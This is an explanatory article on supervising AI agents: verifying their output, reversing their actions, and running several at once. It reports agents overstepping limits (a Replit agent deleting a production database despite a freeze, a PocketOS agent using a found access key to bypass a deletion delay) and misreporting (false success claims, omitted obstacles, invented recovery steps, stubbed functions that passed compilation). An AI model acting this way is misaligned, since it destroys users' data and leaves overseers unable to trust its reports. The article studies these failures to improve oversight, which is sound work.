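In another task, one participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the program was supposed to treat them alike. The participant tried an input that mixed them, and the code failed. Many others never considered which cases the tests had left out.

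The same gap appears in ordinary software work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong branch, so the code never reached the proposed change the user was waiting for. The tests checked only how the code behaved, so they didn't catch the error.

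### Where checking broke down

Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors outside this sequence, which makes 28.

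The biggest drop comes after the first stage. In 23 tasks, people reran an example they already had, or asked the agent to check its code without naming a possible problem. In another five, they tested for a sensible risk that wasn't the actual problem. In five more, they misread proof of the error that was on the screen. Telling these people to check more would probably have led them to rerun the same example more often.

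The second round supports that view. Participants saw the results of their first three programs and then did three more. They were no more likely to do extra checking (91% of tasks, compared with 92% before), but they fixed 51% of the silent errors instead of 28%. Their checks were better targeted, and they recognised errors more often when they saw evidence of them. They may have learned this from seeing their failures, although they had also had more practice by then.

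More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people need to know the work itself to check it.

### Feeling careful, looking careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people easily confuse. Perceived oversight is how carefully someone thinks they checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer could see them do, such as running the code or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error.

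People's confidence barely indicated whether they were right. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 for silent errors that people fixed and 4.12 for those they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. Some people give higher ratings than others, so a manager couldn't use these scores to tell which of two employees checks more carefully.

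Typing speed and mouse movement also didn't distinguish the errors people fixed from those they missed, and eye tracking and heart measurements gave no reliable sign. But people paused more in the tasks where they fixed the error, spending 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% where they missed it. They may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, though it isn't possible to tell which from the pauses alone. A company that judges its reviewers by their activity could penalise the ones who stop to read.

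Time spent was a stronger clue. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the 10.8 minutes include time spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that looking for five more minutes would catch more errors.

Seeing a failure may make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the error came in the task right after one whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This fits automation complacency, since a single success seems to have been enough to relax them. The 9% comes from just six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Over the whole experiment, people fixed about the same share of silent errors before a visible failure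 (39%) as after one (40%), so any boost was brief. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

The study used short programs with planted errors, and several participants said the stakes felt low. Programmers might check their own company's code more carefully, but they would have far more of it to check.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Someone short of time may skip the trace and read only the agent's closing message. *CURA* measured how reliable that message is, using a computer-use agent on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The agent failed 71 tasks but claimed success at the end of 64 of them, and in 61 of those 64 it acknowledged no obstacle. It never used the command it had for declaring failure. Of the other seven failures, six ended when the agent ran out of steps and one when a content filter stopped it.

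The agent solved 80.3% of all the tasks and 80.7% of those where it claimed success, so a person who read "done" knew almost nothing beyond the agent's average success rate.

The trace held better clues. In one failed run, the agent wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported that the task was done. The researchers searched every run for similar signs of trouble, such as "going in circles" or "not working". By their counts, the agent failed 31% of the runs that contained such a phrase and 7% of those that didn't. Part of the gap is due to length, because failed runs were 2.4 times longer and had more room for these phrases. A person with 20 results to review could still start with the long runs and those containing such phrases. This would miss failures that happen quickly and without any sign of difficulty, and the method will become less useful if models put less of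 their reasoning into words.

The figures come from one agent built on one model, and the researchers found no evidence that it deceived anyone strategically. Other tests have found very different rates. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false claims of success made up 44% to 52% of failures in customer-service tests where only the agent could act on the system. The share was 3% where a simulated customer could also check the system. The tests differed in other ways, but the customer's independent check is a plausible reason for the gap.

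Whether an agent reports its work accurately can depend as much on the form of the request as on the model. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) looked at what six models reported after one of their tools failed, and found that 22.8% of the responses falsely claimed success. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85% in scenarios that forced a choice and close to zero for neutral requests. A product that makes an agent pick between "completed" and "not completed" might therefore get fewer false claims by adding a third option, "I couldn't confirm this".

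An agent can also accurately report what it saw and still be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) includes a task where an agent had to return a product to an online shop. The researchers blocked the return and sent back a forged success message. The agent accepted the message and finished without opening the order to check its status. Real websites also sometimes confirm a request that later fails.

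An agent's report can also leave out problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the problem. The models scored about the same as their predecessor on most other alignment tests. The system card, summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), refers to "known obstacles", meaning that the models had run into the problems they left out. A person who receives a sales summary for 12 months might never learn that the file for March wouldn't open. Asking the agent to list everything it couldn't find, open or finish takes little effort, but the agent may leave things out of that list too.

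### A procedure for checking a result

No study has tested the following four steps together. Some have direct evidence, and others are inferences from how people and agents failed.

1. **List the requirements.** Write down what the answer must satisfy before reading the agent's version. For the aquarium, that means two adults, children aged five and two, four visits, and passes compared with daily tickets. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a ready-made list as part of their third display. It may have saved time, but it didn't help people catch more errors. Writing the list oneself is an untested attempt to avoid the false confidence that came with it.

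2. **Surface the assumptions.** Ask which facts the agent filled in. Here they would include the child's ticket price, the day of the visit and where the family lives. The same display contained a list of assumptions, so researchers have tested this step only in combination with the first. Two participants in the second study did use the assumptions to find errors, and people in both studies liked having them.

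3. **Look for evidence that could prove the result wrong.** Decide what a mistake would look like, then go and look for it. If the agent estimated the child's price, no screenshot will show that price, so the person should search for the screenshot. For a program, the person should make up a case that the supplied tests leave out, such as two classes that touch. This step has support from observation. Programmers fixed 26 of the 35 silent errors for which they had produced revealing evidence, and 2 of the other 36. The better programmers may have been more likely to produce such evidence in the first place, and no experiment has yet shown that telling people to look for it works.

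4. **Verify one point independently.** Choose a point that would change the answer a lot and that has little behind it, then check it at a source the agent didn't supply. The family could look up the child's price on the aquarium's own website. For an action, open the order, the calendar or the shopping cart and see whether the change is there. For people, this step is an inference. The evidence for agents is striking, though. *Experience Rot* (2026) examined agents whose stored experience of a tool was out of date. Of the runs that began with the old way of using it, 94 of the 97 in which the agent read back the result succeeded, and 183 of the 184 in which it didn't read back failed. The agents weren't assigned at random to read back, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

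Sometimes the fourth step turns up nothing, as when the aquarium's site doesn't list the price for that day. The family can then work out the saving using the lowest plausible price. If the passes are still cheaper, they can buy them without knowing the exact price. If the answer depends on the price, they should phone the aquarium before buying.

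## Undoing what an agent has done

A family that notices a wrong ticket price before the agent buys their aquarium passes loses only a little time. After the purchase, they have to ask the aquarium for a refund, which it may refuse.

### Why undo is harder for an agent

In a text editor, Undo restores an earlier version of the document that the program keeps in its own memory. *Task-State Governance* (2026) contrasts this with a computer-use agent, whose work spans several applications. An agent that arranges the Chicago trip may charge a card, reserve a seat, add a calendar entry and email a colleague. No single program stores the earlier state of everything these actions changed, and cancelling the flight does not retract the email.

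Some of these effects also depend on other people. The airline sets the refund, and the colleague may already have changed a meeting. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep working across sessions, found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified offered any rollback mechanism.

People may not know what needs undoing. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, includes cases where a change goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. An agent that sees only the error may repeat a payment that has already succeeded. Sometimes the screen can't show whether an action worked. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024) gives the example of turning off a garden watering system from a phone, where someone may have to check the garden.

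### Reversible, repairable and irreversible actions

*UndoBench* and *Task-State Governance* both sort actions into three classes. The examples here come from the second.

| Class | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted | Nothing |
| Repairable at a cost | Notifying people by mistake, then sending a cancellation | People have read both messages |
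| Irreversible | Deleting an account's archive | The data is gone |

Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored only if a good copy exists. *Task-State Governance* counts completed payments as irreversible, but a regular supplier will usually return an overpayment, while a fraudster won't. Sometimes only part of a mistake can be undone. If an agent publishes a private file and then deletes it, the owner can restore the file, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) rightly does not treat that as proof that the disclosure has been undone.

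### Ways to keep a mistake repairable

The simplest method is for the agent to prepare a draft and a person to send it. This works only if the agent can't send the draft itself, and it catches only errors that the person can see.

Replit, a platform where people build apps with an agent, offers two kinds of recovery. The first uses checkpoints, which are saved copies of a project at one moment. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the app's files, its development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database that customers use. Owners can restore that database separately, by default to any second in the past seven days. The restore replaces the live data, so an owner who discovers at 5 p.m. that the agent deleted records at noon, and restores the database to just before then, would also lose the afternoon's genuine orders. Replit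 lets people inspect the old data before they decide, which is worth doing because they can't return to the newer data after restoring.

With staged changes, the agent works on a provisional version and a person commits the result. *Cordon* (2026) extends the idea beyond files, holding back irreversible effects until software can check the whole task. This check can catch harm that isn't visible in any single step, as when the invoice agent copied private rows into an ordinary-looking file. But some actions can't wait for the check. For example, an agent can't get a booking reference for a flight until it has bought the ticket. The software must also be able to identify which actions to hold, and *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) claims protection only for irreversible actions that someone has classified correctly.

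Delayed execution gives people time to cancel, but an agent can bypass the delay. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's database, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The database was hosted by Railway, whose dashboard waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, that the agent found an access key on the user's computer and sent the command through Railway's interface for programs, which had no delay. The same command made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to that interface and to the backups. A delay still helps only if someone notices in time; a deletion ordered on Friday evening would become permanent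 on Sunday evening, before anyone returned to work.

The last method is a compensating action, such as a refund or a cancellation, which offsets an effect without erasing it. It may carry a fee or need another company's consent. It can also fail halfway, and *UndoBench* includes this fault. If the connection drops during a refund, the agent should check the customer's account before trying again, or it may refund the money twice.

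### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without approval prompts.) They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They found 205 of the reports on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of software vulnerabilities. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw that had not yet been shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

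In the 207 reports of harm or attacks, excluding unknown outcomes, the damage was unrecoverable in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to reverse in 31%. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, and gave a false account of events, including invented recovery steps, in another 11%.

Many of the 290 reports had more than one cause:

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Example |
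|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Told to delete a file named "~", an agent deleted the user's home folder, which that symbol also stands for |
| The program around the model | 218 | The program blocked its own deletion tool, but the agent could delete files with a typed command |
| The user's review | 105 | The user had turned on automatic approval, or the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do |

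These reports can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions that went well. People are also more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% probably overstates how often damage is permanent.

Version control, the history that programmers keep of their code, would not have recorded much of this damage. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project folder, and Git, the most common version control system, tracks only selected files inside a project. An agent can also delete the history along with those files.

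Stopping the agent may not help much either. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person who took ten seconds to press stop would lose more than 4,000 files. Restoring the files requires a copy made before the command runs.

### A filesystem that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem (the software that stores and retrieves a computer's files) that sits between the agent and the real files:

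1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts every change in a separate store, so the agent sees the new version while the originals stay as they were.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. If a command tries to open a file that the rules don't yet cover, such as a private key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the person. It has to ask first because nothing can undo the reading of a secret.
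4. At the end, the person reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can do neither.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without it, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, once because overwritten settings looked "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The originals survived in all 11 because the changes still needed approval.

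No person reviewed those last three, so the test doesn't show that someone would have rejected them. A tired reviewer may well approve changes that seemed reasonable to the agent. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot, whereas a real build can change thousands of files.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code's success rate was 98% without YoloFS and 99% with it, and its requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex completed every task and also averaged 0.4 requests, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is recovery rather than fewer interruptions. YoloFS can undo only changes to files, so it can't recall an email or restore a database on another company's server.

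### How people want an agent to repair harm

When no saved copy exists, the agent or a person has to work out a repair. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which repairs people prefer. They had language models write scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible recovery plans. People with programming skills then made 1,130 paired judgements, each time rating two plans on eight qualities and choosing one.

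People favoured quick, targeted repairs. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point out of five for speed raised a plan's odds of being chosen by about 29%, and an extra point for focus raised them by 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. In an earlier, smaller round, one participant rejected a plan as "mostly paperwork". An agent that has posted a file in the wrong place should therefore take it down first and propose new access rules later.

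That is a reasonable default, but people's preferences varied a lot. In the 130 cases where two people judged the same pair, their agreement scored only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For two equally popular plans, that means agreeing about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If time allows, the agent should offer a choice of repairs.

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security, with a limit of 15 or 50 steps. In one, an agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company's general chat channel. A good recovery deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and explains the mistake, but it can't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already opened the file.

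People watched videos of two recoveries from the same harm and picked the better one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but two of them first generated ten plans and had another model choose one.

| How the agent chose a plan | Rating compared with the plain agent | Estimated preference over the plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| A small model trained on the 1,130 judgements | +120 points | 67% |
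| A general model given a written list of the eight qualities | +75 points | 61% |

Choosing among several plans helps, especially with the 15-step limit. But these ratings only rank the agents against each other, and the better of two recoveries may still leave the file exposed, so they can't establish the paper's other conclusion, that unaided agents perform poorly. Each task also began with the harm already identified, whereas most agents in the file-damage reports carried on without noticing the damage.

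### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, Fortune (2025) reported. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he seems to have believed this at first. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin later recovered the data himself.

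Separate databases for development and production would have limited the damage most, because the agent could have wiped a test copy without touching the real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation afterwards, along with better rollback and a planning-only mode. The freeze failed because it didn't block the agent's commands. YoloFS wouldn't have protected a database held elsewhere, and a 48-hour delay would have worked only if it covered the route the agent used.

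Recovery was possible in this case, but the agent's wrong answer could have stopped Lemkin from trying. He told Fortune that he "would have challenged that" if he had known what he knows now. After a loss, people should keep the agent from making further changes while they check the service's documentation or ask its support staff about recovery options.

### A procedure for choosing a control

1. **List what the agent could change or reveal.** Include anything it could reach with stored keys or typed commands. For each action, note how someone would undo it, how long that stays possible and who would have to agree.
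2. **Ban what the task doesn't need and nobody could repair.** Reading password files and deleting backups usually belong here. Enforce the ban by withholding the access.
3. **Use a snapshot when the effects stay inside systems you control.** The agent can then edit files or test data without asking. Store the copies where it can't delete them, keep them for longer than people usually take to notice a mistake, and practise restoring one.
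4. **Use a delay when the action can wait.** Payments and permanent deletions often can. Apply the delay to every route, tell a named person what is pending, and make it long enough to cover a weekend.
5. **Use a prompt when a necessary action can't wait and would be hard to repair.** An urgent email to a customer is an example. The prompt should state that nobody can recall it, in line with the advice of Salerno and colleagues to make reversibility clearer in permission requests.
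6. **Let the agent proceed when repair is cheap.** If cancelling a hotel costs $10 and the agent books the wrong one once in 50 times, the average loss is 20 cents, which is less than a minute of most people's time is worth. Cap the number of bookings, because the same mistake repeated 500 times would cost $5,000.

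## Running several agents at once

While one agent works unattended, its user can start another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents. Most worked with two to four at a time, and typically started the extra ones to fill time spent waiting. The extra agents eliminated the waiting, and one participant said that with five or six running, he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

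### What current tools provide

Tools for running several agents have four main features:

- **Task lists.** The person writes down pieces of work and assigns them to agents. In Claude Code's agent teams, according to Anthropic, several agents share one list and can message each other.
- **Separate workspaces.** Each agent edits its own copy of the project, often made with a Git feature called a worktree, so agents can't overwrite each other's files.
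- **Status labels.** A label shows whether an agent is working, waiting or done.
- **Review queues.** Finished work collects in one place until someone looks at it.

Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* introduced a single screen to replace a row of terminal windows. The screen groups background agents under "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", though an agent can be listed as "Completed" before anyone has checked its work. Each row shows the agent's latest status or question, and the user can answer without reading the agent's full trace.

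Separate workspaces can postpone conflicts between agents without preventing them. *Context as a Resource* (2026) describes agents whose changes pass their own tests but fail when merged, because the agents altered the same parts of the program. Long and colleagues' prototype checks for such overlaps before the agents start. In their example, two tasks change the file tickets.py, so the tool schedules one after the other.

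Each task should also have its own conversation. *Switch-SWE* (2026) moved seven coding agents between unfinished tasks within one session, and their completion rate on the main tasks was 11.5 percentage points lower than in uninterrupted sessions.

More agents don't help if they all do the same part of the job. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which 17 agents investigated how a log-highlighting program behaved, but none was assigned to write the new version.

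### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of agents one person can keep usefully busy. The idea comes from robotics. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) estimates it like this:

fan-out = (running time without attention + attention time) ÷ attention time

Suppose an agent runs for 24 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of a person's time for answers and new instructions. One person can handle (24 + 6) ÷ 6 = 5 agents in each 30-minute cycle. If checking each result takes another 9 minutes, each agent needs 15 minutes of attention, and fan-out, the number of agents one person can handle, falls to (24 + 15) ÷ 15 = 2.6.

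Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, instead divide the time a robot is active by the attention it needs. For an agent that stops while the person deals with it, this gives 4 and 1.6. Each figure is lower by one because it leaves out the agent the person is attending to, which isn't running.

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with simulated robots that searched mazes. Eight people raced for prize money, with 18 robots each. On average, they kept 1.5 robots moving when using the simplest kind, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles. In another set of races, a lower-resolution screen forced people to scroll, and the average for the route-planning robots fell to 4.0. A poor display can therefore reduce the benefit of more capable robots.

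Their first predictions were too high because they used the time a robot could run by itself. People often stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get past an obstacle. Estimates of fan-out for AI agents should likewise be based on how long people actually leave an agent alone.

### Why longer runs may not help

Fan-out depends on the ratio of running time to attention time. In the example, doubling the run to 48 minutes raises fan-out from 2.6 to 4.2 if attention stays at 15 minutes. But a longer run usually produces more to check. If checking time doubles to 18 minutes, fan-out rises only to 3. If checking takes 24 minutes, perhaps because an early mistake affects everything after it, fan-out is back at 2.6.

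A person who reads all the code can supervise far fewer agents at once. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Even the fastest reader would need 3.5 minutes to read what the slowest agent writes in one. Fan-out is then about 1.3, however long the agent runs. Agents also spend time searching and running tests, which raises the figure somewhat, but a person with five busy coding agents is almost certainly not reading all their code.

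Several agents can produce results faster than one person can review them. If five agents work continuously and each task takes 24 minutes, they produce 100 results in an eight-hour day. A person who needs 15 minutes per result can review only 32. A tool could prevent this backlog by starting no new tasks while, say, five or more results are waiting for review.

### Waiting and switching

The formula assumes that the person responds the moment an agent needs something. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that drones spend waiting:

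fan-out = running time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

The table applies this to the example. The times for switching and waiting are invented.

| Time added per run | Total besides the 24-minute run | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and instructions, 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 5.0 |
| Checking the result, 9 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.6 |
| Remembering what this agent was doing, 3 minutes | 18 minutes | 2.3 |
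| Waiting for the person, 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 2.0 |

To measure waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, mostly with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. Counting the waits reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. The main cause was that people didn't notice when a drone needed them. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the person was busy with another drone.

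The 36% reduction came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person objected within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the result suggests that dashboards that give people more to adjust can distract them.

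Waiting for the operator matters less for many AI agents than for drones. A drone can fly into danger while its operator is busy elsewhere, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question only loses time. An agent that has gone wrong and is still running is more like the drone.

Cummings and Mitchell could not separately measure the time people took to switch between drones, because mouse movements don't show when someone has understood a drone's situation again. Olsen and Goodrich thought this switching time was probably the largest limit on fan-out, whatever the robots could do. One of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed said he "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" by the time he returned to it. An agent can also distract people before they switch back to it. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) described monitoring the agent while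 trying to do something else, since it might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment.

### A test with several coding agents

Long and colleagues tested whether their prototype reduced these burdens. The prototype plans which tasks can run together, keeps summaries of each session, and flags agents needing attention on a dashboard. Sixteen Microsoft employees had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with it, and another 20 minutes for a similar set with ordinary tools.

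| Average | Ordinary tools | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help, rated out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control, rated out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The rate of completed tasks rose by 63%, but there was no statistically significant difference in control or in how well people thought they had redirected the agents. One of the two participants who didn't prefer the prototype said she had ended up "not thinking as hard".

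Participants didn't have to review or merge code, and the researchers checked only that each task reported as complete had a matching change in the program. In the worked example, this would include the 6 minutes of answers and instructions but not the 9 minutes of checking. The study is good evidence that a dashboard helps people notice waiting agents, but people may not be able to use as many agents responsibly in normal work.

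### Two large rewrites

Some projects use far more agents than anyone could follow individually. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, his widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days. At peak, about 64 Claude agents ran at once. The model use before the new code was merged would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices.

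Sumner supervised up to four workflows, each of which gave tasks to 16 agents. He didn't deal with each agent in turn, so this isn't a fan-out of 64 in the formula's sense. When something went wrong, he had the workflow's instructions changed instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, for example, agents sharing a workspace used Git commands that disrupted each other's unfinished work, so he banned those commands. Later, some agents got around compile errors by replacing the failing functions with empty ones, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

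The new version added more than a million lines. At 40 lines a minute, reading them once would take 420 hours, and the whole project lasted only 264. Sumner had to choose what to check himself:

- **Before the work.** He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and read the resulting guide. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
- **During the work.** He read the workflows' output for signs of trouble and compared much of the old and new code side by side. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two.
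- **Before merging.** He confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried a number of commands on his own computer.

He left the rest to software. The compiler, which translates code into a runnable program, found about 16,000 errors at one stage, and agents worked through them. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks on each of the three platforms he lists. These tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being rewritten.

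At least 19 bugs still got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from finished builds, so the program worked in developers' tests but sometimes failed in the version for users. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the new version fixes.

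The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the code, which still needed security reviews and further testing before a full release. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a Claude model before its public release. His estimate that the job would otherwise have taken three engineers about a year is plausible but untested. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes ordinary rewrites that were estimated at nine months and took more than two years. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", so a less experienced team shouldn't expect the same result just by starting 64 agents.

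The second case is a rewrite of Git in Rust. Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, had wanted such a version for 15 years. In *Grit*, he describes using agents to write it and reports that it passes Git's entire test suite.

Both projects copied a program whose correct behaviour was already written down in thousands of tests. Having those tests removes much of the checking that keeps fan-out low. A team building something new has to decide what correct behaviour is and write the tests, and a person has to make at least some of those decisions.

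### Sorting by risk and grouping questions

When several agents need attention, the interface can help a person choose among them. Olsen and Goodrich compare three methods, using the example of a security guard watching many cameras. Showing each camera in turn takes no effort from the guard, who may miss a fast intruder. Letting the guard choose from all the pictures leads to better choices but takes more work. Software can also pick the camera with the most movement, but this fails on windy nights, when the trees move too.

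A status label such as "Needs input" sorts agents by whether they are waiting rather than by risk, so an agent asking about the colour of a button would rank above one that has finished changing the payment system. A better queue would put irreversible actions and changes to sensitive data first, followed by long runs and those with signs of trouble. The evidence for this order is indirect. Runs with signs of trouble failed more often in the *CURA* tests, but nobody tested whether sorting by those signs helped people find more errors. The queue should also include a few random low-risk results, since the sorting will sometimes be wrong.

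Grouping an agent's questions reduces switching. If returning to an agent takes three minutes, a user who answers five questions separately spends 15 minutes on switching alone, compared with three minutes if the questions are grouped. Only two people in the Magentic-UI trial said they wanted questions grouped. Grouping also makes the agent wait or guess, so once a run has started, it suits minor questions better than questions about the goal.

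### Agents that review other agents

A reviewing agent can take over some of the checking. In the Bun project, two agents reviewed each change and another applied their corrections. The reviewers were told to assume the change was wrong, and they didn't see the explanation from the agent that wrote it. They caught faults that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice.

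Those examples show that the reviews found real bugs, but the share they found is unknown because Sumner didn't run the project without reviewers or count every bug the reviews missed.

The main objection is that the reviewers may have the same blind spots as the author, since all of them were Claude. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults would together miss only 4% if their misses were unrelated, but still 20% if they missed the same ones. Hiding the author's explanation prevents it from persuading the reviewers but can't correct a misunderstanding that comes from their shared training.

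The 19 faults in Bun are consistent with this objection, since similar-looking code could mislead the author and both reviewers in the same way. But they don't prove it, because the tests also missed those faults, and a human reviewer might have missed them too. The same objection applies to automated action review when one model family both proposes and judges an action.

A reviewing agent that uses another company's model may make different mistakes, though both models probably learned from much of the same public code. Compilers and tests are more independent because they don't rely on a model's reading of the code, but agents can write tests that repeat their own misunderstanding. Teams can measure part of the problem by giving the reviewing agent old changes with known faults and counting the ones it misses.

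When a reviewer warns of a serious fault, the tool should also hold the change until someone has dealt with the warning, because a warning alone may not stop people from accepting the code. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had explicitly warned them about it.

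## Testing whether people catch the agent's mistakes

A team that adds a warning, a new approval prompt or a shorter trace needs to check whether the change helps people catch more of the agent's mistakes. The most direct way is a seeded-error test, in which researchers plant known errors among correct results and record which errors people find. Hossain and colleagues used this kind of test to compare approval prompts, and Dissanayake and colleagues used it to study how programmers check code.

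### How to run a seeded-error test

Suppose the retailer wants to compare two screens on which bookkeepers approve the payments that its agent can't settle alone.

1. **Choose realistic tasks.** Use past invoices, and recruit the bookkeepers who normally handle them. Include several kinds of error, because results for one kind may not apply to another. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed some silent errors far more often than others, a difference that hadn't shown up in the pilot. Each error should appear equally often on both screens, or the screen with the easier errors will seem better.
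2. **Plant known errors among correct results.** Change the bank account on one invoice and leave a credit note out of another. Decide beforehand what will count as catching each error. Check the correct results too: Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took questions from an existing benchmark and had to update answers that had changed since its release. Make sure that no planted payment can reach the bank.
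3. **Hide the purpose.** Tell people that they are in a study and get their consent, but describe it as a study of how they work with the agent. Keep their results until the end. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants saw some results halfway through, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.
4. **Record decisions, time and confidence.** Offer "not enough information" as an answer, so that people who can't tell don't have to guess. Ask anyone who refuses a payment to name the problem, since a refusal for the wrong reason isn't a catch. Asking people to think aloud reveals their reasoning but makes the times longer.
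5. **Debrief.** Explain which errors were planted and why. Ask what people noticed but didn't report. A bookkeeper who saw the new account number and assumed that a colleague had checked it needs different help from one who never looked.

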